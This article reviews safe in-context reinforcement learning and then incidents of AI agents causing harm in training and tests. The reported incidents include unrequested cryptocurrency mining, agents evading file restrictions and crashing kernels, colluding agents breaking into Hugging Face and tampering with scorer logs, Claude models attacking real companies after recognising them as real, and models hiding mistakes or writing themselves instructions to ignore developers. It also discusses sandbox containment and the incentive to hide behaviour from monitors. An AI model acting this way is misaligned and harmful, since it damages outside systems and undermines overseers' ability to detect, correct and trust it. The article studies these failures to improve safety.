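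Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) point out in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that tracking the remaining budget is enough to enforce a limit on average cost when actions have predictable results, but not when chance is involved. Suppose the budget is 1, and a certain move costs 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is 1, so the agent may make it. If the move costs nothing, the agent still has its whole budget and may make it again. The expected cost of this plan is 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9, nearly twice the budget. For such settings, Brahmanage and Kumar track a quantity other than the exact remaining budget.

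### Obstacles the agent cannot see

Moeini and colleagues built three kinds of test. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent has up to 30 steps per attempt to move around a 9 by 9 grid, and it perceives only its own position. It earns 1 point for reaching a hidden goal, which ends the attempt, and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on a hidden obstacle. One map has 25 obstacles. The agent can find an obstacle only by stepping on it, so it must incur some cost to learn to avoid them.

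SafeDarkMujoco is similar, but uses the Point and Car robots in continuous space, without the lidar that let them detect hazards in Safety Gym. In SafeVelocity, two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, face speed limits that did not appear in training.

In the first two tests, goals and obstacles tend to be near the centre of the map during training and near the edges during testing. Under SafeDarkRoom's formula, an obstacle is about ten times as likely to be placed in a given cell next to the centre as in a given corner during training, and about a tenth as likely during testing. An agent that had only memorised where obstacles usually are would therefore do badly.

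SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over repeated attempts in every environment. Safe AD improved more slowly in SafeDarkRoom. With the Point and Car robots, it earned more reward over time but did not reduce its cost, and with Ant, its cost rose while its reward fell. Moeini and colleagues also tested two *meta-learning* methods, which train a network to adapt to a new task through a few weight updates. In the speed tests, SafeMeta earned more reward than the other method but did not reduce its violations. Neither meta-learning method carries a record of past attempts from one episode to the next.

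SCARED earned more reward when its cost budget was larger, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. Safe AD also had a budget, but in SafeDarkRoom its total reward tended to fall as the budget grew.

The comparison with Safe AD may make distillation look worse than it is. Moeini and colleagues trained Safe AD on histories from PPO-Lagrangian, and its reward with HalfCheetah was negative in every attempt. A later version trained on better histories had an average reward of 207 on a similar test, though with different tasks.

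### Checking each action against the allowance

SCARED learns to take its allowance into account, but nothing checks an action before the agent takes it. In May 2026, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues from the same group added a check in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They train four networks to predict how much cost an action will lead to by the end of the episode, and use the highest prediction. If that prediction exceeds the remaining allowance by x, the shield multiplies the action's probability by e⁻ˣ and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

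Suppose the agent has an allowance of 2 left and, without the shield, would choose a shortcut 60% of the time and a detour 40% of the time. The predicted costs are 5 for the shortcut and 1.5 for the detour. The shortcut exceeds the allowance by 3, so its weight falls from 0.6 to about 0.03, and the agent now takes it about 7% of the time. The shield rarely rules an action out completely. It was more lenient in the experiments than in this example, because it used an allowance 25% or 50% larger than the amount remaining.

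Kwon and colleagues compared SCARED with and without the shield over a range of budgets:

| Task | Change in total reward | Change in average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54% | −44% |
| SafeDarkMujoco, Point | +36% | −2% |
| SafeDarkMujoco, Car | +10% | −1% |
| SafeVelocity, Ant | +31% | −74% |
| SafeVelocity, HalfCheetah | −39% | −81% |

With Point and Car, the shielded agents at first incurred more cost than SCARED alone. From the third attempt with Point and the second with Car, their average cost was 25% and 20% lower, respectively. Most of that advantage disappears when the earlier attempts are included.

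The shield's stated objective permits this pattern because it limits the average cost over all K attempts, whereas SCARED's objective limits the cost of each one. With 15 attempts and a budget of 5, an agent could incur a cost of 75 in the first attempt and none afterwards, and still meet the shield's limit.

In SafeDarkRoom, SCARED alone reached the goal in 62% of attempts and hit an average of 1.66 obstacles per attempt. With the shield, it reached the goal in 90% of attempts and hit an average of 0.87. Over 50 attempts, that is 83 hits without the shield and about 44 with it. The map has 25 obstacles, so even the shielded agent must have hit some of them more than once. The budget permits these repeated hits, although one hit is enough to reveal where an obstacle is.

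Both agents also depend on a limited context. For Point and Car, the context used in training held about 20 attempts. Kwon and colleagues let the shielded agents continue for 100 attempts, always showing them only as much recent history as they had seen in training:

| Robot | Reward at attempt 20 | Reward at attempt 100 | Cost at attempt 20 | Cost at attempt 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.64 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 11.5 |
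| Car | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

A tester who stopped at attempt 20 would have approved a Point robot that later did more than six times as much harm per attempt, even though its weights had not changed by attempt 100. The simulated customer service agent's safety collapsed at round 60, so language agents can also deteriorate late, though perhaps for different reasons.

### Copying a more careful learner

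The second follow-up, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, November 2026), returns to distillation and argues that the histories of an ordinary safe learning algorithm are poor examples to copy. These histories show a policy improving under one fixed cost limit, but not how to explore an unfamiliar environment at low cost or what to do when the cost budget is nearly used up.

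They therefore wrote a teacher for the network to copy. In the grid world, the teacher tries a new move with a probability that depends on its remaining allowance B:

0.1 + 0.9 × B/15

With its full cost budget of 15, the teacher always tries something new, and with 5 left it does so 40% of the time. Otherwise it waits, but never more than twice in a row. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest route it knows to be free of obstacles. The teacher sees only what the network will see, so the network can in principle learn to do the same.

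The researchers also varied the teacher's starting budget. In the grid world, networks trained on the resulting histories reached higher rewards and hit about 0.8 fewer obstacles per attempt than networks trained on histories with one fixed budget. In the navigation tasks, their reward nearly doubled, but their costs did not consistently fall.

The other change, called A-Lag, is a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts while the agent is in use. It starts at zero and makes actions with a high predicted immediate cost less likely as it rises. After each attempt, the update in the grid world is:

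new λ = λ + (cost of the attempt − budget)/15, kept between 0 and 1

If the budget is 5 and the first attempt has a cost of 11, the multiplier λ rises to 0.4. If the second attempt has a cost of 2, λ falls to 0.2. Only λ changes, while the network's weights stay frozen. But λ can respond only after an attempt exceeds the budget, so it gives no protection during the first attempt.

Kwon and colleagues compared A-Lag with a version of Safe AD trained on the same teacher's histories. In each cell, the first figure is for Safe AD and the second for A-Lag:

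| Task | Final reward | Average cost | Attempts over budget | Average excess, over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.89, 0.83 | 3.85, 3.45 | 23%, 18% | 0.60, 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 0.17, 0.16 | 10.0, 9.7 | 14%, 14% | 4.2, 3.9 |
| CarGoal | 0.49, 0.46 | 14.8, 11.8 | 21%, 16% | 5.8, 4.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 207, 219 | 3.7, 3.6 | 12%, 16% | 2.5, 2.0 |
| Ant | 351, 286 | 5.6, 4.1 | 36%, 18% | 2.2, 2.2 |

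A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five tasks, but the reduction was modest and usually came with less reward. The reduction also depended on the training histories. In another experiment with different mixtures of strong and weak teachers, A-Lag had the lower cost in only 16 of 25 cases. With Ant, the multiplier does not explain the improvement, since the same network had an average cost of 3.5 with the multiplier switched off and 4.1 with it on. The paper does not compare A-Lag with SCARED or the shield, because those agents trained by interacting with their environments rather than from fixed histories.

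The last two columns may be more useful than the method. Earlier work on safe ICRL judged safety mainly by average cost, which can hide frequent violations. On HalfCheetah, budgets ranged from 0 to 15 and A-Lag's average cost was 3.6, yet about one attempt in six went over budget. On Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD but by about twice as much each time, so the average excess was nearly the same for both.

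### Could language agents learn this way?

Nobody appears to have applied safe ICRL to a language model yet, though the field is new and such work may exist. Language models do have the basic ability it requires. Moeini and colleagues cite research in which models kept improving when their context included earlier attempts and a reward for each. Adding a cost beside each reward would be a small change to the text.

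Other work on language models uses parts of the idea. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives agents a hard budget for spending on tool calls. Each tool has a listed price per call, so the agent can know what a call will cost before making it, but no such list exists for harm. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats text generation as a constrained Markov decision process and learns the constraints from data, but does not deal with exploration over repeated attempts.

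The biggest difficulty is the cost signal. SCARED's agent learns of each collision at the step where it happens. In the database example, the guessing agent learned of its first 40 wrong deletions only the next morning, so with a budget of 5, its remaining allowance would have stayed at 5 all night. Even an immediate signal would not have helped if a single command deleted all 40 records. In SafeDarkRoom a step can cost at most 1, so an agent can stop when its allowance runs out. A language agent can use up eight times its allowance with one such command, so it would need a good prediction of the cost before acting, which the shield tries to provide.

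The budget also renews with every attempt. That makes sense on a grid where collisions don't damage the obstacles, but customer records deleted in one attempt are still missing in the next. A company that could tolerate losing five records in total would need a single budget for all ten nights. Ten separate budgets of five would permit 50 deletions, almost as many as the 52 the guessing agent made with no budget.

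New tasks for a language agent can also differ from its training tasks in more ways than these tests cover. SafeDarkRoom moves the obstacles, but stepping on one always has a cost of 1. A language agent may meet a kind of harm that never had a cost in training. Moeini and colleagues say their method needs a cost signal and a suitable budget, does not remove the risk from hazards the designer failed to model, and should be used with human oversight.

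The test-time budget does not cover harm done in pretraining. SCARED trained for about a million steps in SafeDarkRoom, which is at least 33,000 attempts of up to 30 steps each. In testing, the agent hit obstacles 83 times in 50 attempts. At that rate, it would have hit them more than 55,000 times in pretraining, and the true number is probably higher because an untrained agent is clumsier. These collisions were all simulated, but the method moves most of the trial and error into pretraining rather than removing it.

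A simpler approach would be to state the budget in a language agent's instructions, for example by telling it to delete no more than five genuine records while it works out the code. The agent might comply, but Safe AD also received its budget as an input and did not respond to it consistently, whereas SCARED had trained under many budgets with a penalty for exceeding them. A tester could check a language agent in the same way, by giving it several budgets, keeping its notes between attempts, and recording whether the harm in each attempt changes with the budget.

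## Harm while language agents are being trained and tested

The networks that learned to avoid hidden obstacles had most of their collisions in simulated pretraining. Language agents also do much of their trial and error before release, but they practise with working tools, such as a shell, a file system and sometimes the internet. In *agentic reinforcement learning*, a developer lets a language agent attempt tasks with these tools, rewards success and updates the agent's weights, which may be frozen once the model is released.

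### Many attempts, then an update

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe this training at the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a loop. The current model works on tasks in sandboxes, where it reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results. A program then scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code the agent wrote. The training algorithm uses the attempts and scores to update the model's weights, and the updated model starts on the next tasks.

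Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, each in its own sandbox, and two of them pass the tests. A passing attempt earns a reward of 1 and a failing one earns 0, so the average is 0.25. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below, so the update makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.

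If the agent ran short of disk space during one of the passing attempts and deleted a folder of backups, that attempt still gets a reward of 1. The update then makes the deletion more likely, along with everything else the agent did in that attempt. An attempt that deleted the backups and failed scores 0, the same as one that failed and broke nothing. If the PointGoal robot trained on reward alone, its training wouldn't penalize harm either.

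A developer can add a check for harm, but engineers have many other problems to watch for. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a catalogue of what goes wrong in this kind of training, has chapters on models that collapse, rewards that models exploit and infrastructure that breaks, but none on damage outside the training system.

One unit of DeepSeek's system has about 160 machines and runs about 3 million sandboxes for training and evaluation on a typical day, with up to 380,000 open at once. If only one sandbox in a million did damage outside itself, there would be about three incidents a day, or about 1,100 a year.

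### Cryptocurrency mining that nobody asked for

*Let It Flow* (December 2025), a report by a team at Alibaba on a coding agent called ROME, describes harm during training. Each task ran in its own sandbox, with rules about which networks it could reach. The company's firewall nevertheless raised severe alerts about attempts to reach the internal network from the training servers, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

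The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. The team checked the training logs and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had, on its own initiative, opened a remote connection to an outside address and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in a prompt or required by the tasks.

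The problem did not show up in the training curves, which typically track reward. An agent can mine on the side without affecting whether its code passes the tests. The firewall in effect supplied a cost signal, but that signal went to the security team and was not used in training.

*Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and calls it an instrumental side effect of using tools. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. Mining earns no reward on a coding task, so it isn't obvious why training would reinforce it. To show that training was responsible, the team would need to compare how often the model did this before and after reinforcement learning, but its account of the incident doesn't include those figures.

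The team responded by building tasks with hidden temptations, such as a chance to finish a code edit faster by changing protected system files, and writing examples of how to complete them safely. It then trained the agent on these examples.

### Agents that crashed the machines they ran on

DeepSeek's agents also damaged the infrastructure around them, sometimes while looking for answers they were not supposed to have. They searched their sandboxes for leftover solutions, tried to forge requests from the user and looked for existing code on the network. After the engineers restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to get around the restriction. The attempt failed, but it corrupted the file system, which then had to shut down.

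Other damage came from ordinary mistakes. One agent searched every file on the machine, which triggered a bug in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, and crashed it. In a security exercise, another agent was supposed to attack a separate target machine, but it ran the attack in its own container, a lightweight sandbox, and crashed its own kernel. A third started a command that printed text endlessly, and the system recorded tens of gigabytes of it.

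Such accidents can spread because sandboxes share hardware. A single machine can hold up to 3,200 containers that share a kernel, so a crash could interrupt thousands of other attempts. A crash could also distort training. If an agent was about to pass its tests when another container crashed the machine, the scorer might record a failure, and the update would then discourage good actions. Huang and colleagues warn that outages of shared services can corrupt rewards in this way.

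The direct harm was to DeepSeek, which lost computing time and storage. This is much less serious than an attack on a stranger, but it is still harm, just as it would be if a household robot broke its owner's vases.

### Tests that reached real systems

The worst published incidents of 2026 happened in tests of models that had not yet been released or that ran without their usual safeguards. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, including Greenblatt, later examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved communication channel. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout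 the test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

One agent's discovery could reach about 1,200 agents through a message board, so these attempts were not independent, although safety tests usually assume that attempts are. A single success could turn hundreds of harmless attempts into harmful ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI models also used an internal software store to pass requests and answers between training attempts that were meant to be separate.

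After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

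- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
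- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. A fourth incident, from January 2026, turned up in August in records that the first search had missed.

Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

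### Exploration, reward-seeking or an open door

A count of harmful events would include nearly all of these cases, but their causes differ. Some agents did harm because they did not know what an action would do, which is the original problem of safe exploration. Others pursued a reward in a way they apparently knew was wrong. Some cases were *containment failures*, in which an action that would have been harmless in a sealed sandbox reached the outside world.

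| Case | What the agent seems to have known | Likely cause | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek agent whose file search crashed the kernel | Nothing about the bug | Exploration | Stronger isolation |
| DeepSeek agent that tried to get around a file restriction | That access was blocked | Reward-seeking | Tasks in which cheating doesn't pay, and access controls |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | That they were trying to fool the scorer | Reward-seeking and containment failure | Both better tasks and stronger isolation |
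| Anthropic's research model | At first, that everything was simulated | Containment failure | A closed connection |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Eventually, that the target was real | Containment failure, then recklessness | A closed connection, and training to stop |
| ROME's mining | Unclear | Unclear | Network limits and safety training |

The column about knowledge is the least certain, because it depends on what the agents wrote while they worked. There is some support for taking those writings seriously, since METR (2025) found that models cheated in its own tests despite being aware that users did not want this.

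In July, Anthropic called its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But by the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it keep believing that nothing is real. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

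A running count of incidents during training could help separate their causes. An agent earns no reward when a crash ends its attempt, so training should make such crashes rarer. Harm that brings in reward should become more common until somebody fixes the task. Incidents caused by an open connection should stop when someone closes it, whatever stage the training has reached. No developer has published a curve that would test these predictions, and some accidents would not fit them. For example, filling a disk with useless text may not affect the reward, in which case training would give the agent no incentive to stop.

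There is experimental evidence that rewarding agents for cheating makes them more dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, where another language model produced all the tool responses, the trained model broke out of its imaginary sandbox and attacked fictional companies. The same model without that training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

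The remedy is to repair the tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of cheating in a model in training and went back to a version from three days earlier. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as exploitable rewards or broken tasks. Going back to earlier weights works like a reset because it removes the cheating the model had learned, but it could not undo anything the model had already done to an outside system.

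A Lagrangian penalty would be riskier for language agents than it was for robots, which couldn't hide constraint violations from the simulator that measured them. If training penalises a language agent whenever a monitor flags its actions, the agent can improve its score by behaving well or by hiding its behaviour. Anthropic adjusted the monitor in its training environments to avoid encouraging models to evade it.

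Counting an agent's harms without using the count in training avoids that incentive, but the records still have to be accurate. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined in METR's investigation were spoofed. The firewall that detected ROME's mining was a more trustworthy source because it did not depend on the agent's own records.

### Containing exploration instead of budgeting it

Engineers mostly deal with this harm by containing the agent. They let it try almost anything in a place where its mistakes affect nobody, and the basic rule is that training must never touch live systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommended simulation and bounded exploration for the same reason in 2016. A cost budget suits hazards that a designer can tolerate in small numbers, such as scuffed floors, but few people would accept a budget that allowed even one break-in. With a budget of zero, an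 untrained agent could hardly try anything, whereas in a sealed sandbox it can make any number of harmless mistakes.

Under Anthropic's rules for outside testers, cybersecurity tests run by default in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The tester checks this isolation before every evaluation and has the model look for a way out under close human supervision. The prompt specifies which targets and actions are allowed, and a monitor ends the run if the agent goes beyond those limits. The tester should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

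Training needed similar changes. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, while it built a program to detect attempts to escape or probe a sandbox. In evaluations, the equivalent program blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It resembles the Blocker that learned to stop catastrophic moves in Atari games. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the program.

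It is hard to seal a sandbox completely because agents need outside resources. A programming task may require software packages, for example, so DeepSeek's training system lets engineers allow one package registry and deny another. Agents then used permitted services to look for ready-made solutions. Huang and colleagues write that no single mechanism can prevent all misbehaviour, and that their access controls are not a general defence against destructive actions such as triggering kernel bugs.

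Developers who rely on containment therefore still need measurements, if only as evidence that it works. The open connection in Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for months, and routinely counting contacts with outside addresses would probably have exposed it sooner.

### When users are the training environment

An agent cannot be contained if it learns from people using it for real work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its agent this way and calls the method real-time reinforcement learning. The reward comes from users' reactions to the agent's work, and Cursor then gives those users the retrained agent. ROME's developers also built a channel for refining their agent from user feedback, though feedback can improve an agent's instructions or tools without changing its weights.

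Cursor runs each new version through coding tests before release to catch any loss of quality. That limits how far a bad update can spread, but it can't prevent harm done by the version already in use, which also collects the training data. Users' reactions also miss some harms. If a programmer accepts a change that damages a database without their noticing, the agent is rewarded for it, and they may not complain until weeks later.

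This resembles the situation Safety Gym's designers expected much more than a sandbox does. It would make sense here to limit harm per thousand sessions and track total harm across all updates, alongside using permission requests and backups.

### What developers disclose

Most disclosures describe individual cases. The six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 included cases of models hiding mistakes and inventing missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI also set deadlines for disclosing future cases. It will publish a case within six business days if it is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations will take longer. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

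Case reports show what can go wrong but rarely how often. For one incident, OpenAI counted 27 summaries in which a model had written itself instructions to ignore its developers. Without the total number of summaries, readers cannot calculate the rate. DeepSeek publishes the number of sandboxes but not the number of crashes. *Let It Flow* sorts ROME's unsafe behaviour into three categories but gives no counts for them in its account of the incident.

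Anthropic has published incident counts along with the number of runs searched, though mainly for tests. Its first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

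All four incidents happened in evaluations, so the search found no break-in of this kind in training. That is more reassuring if many of the transcripts came from training, but the headline total doesn't show how many did. If 200 million did, and each had an independent probability p of containing such an incident, the chance of finding none would be about e^(−200,000,000p). This falls below 5% once p exceeds 1.5 in 100 million, so finding none would rule out rates much higher than that, provided the search missed nothing. But Anthropic's earlier search had missed an incident, and the severity threshold excludes lesser harm, such as the unwanted form submissions that Anthropic described a month later. A search for internet access would also miss an agent that wrecked its own machine.

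*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates of smaller misdeeds found by automated monitoring. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. A long task can take hundreds of responses, so the rates per task would be higher. If each response independently had a 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction, a task with 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of at least one such event.

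None of these figures is a cost rate for a whole training run, like Safety Gym's. Calculating one would require both the number of incidents and the number of attempts. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Such logs would provide the number of incidents, and developers already know the number of attempts because they pay for the computing time.
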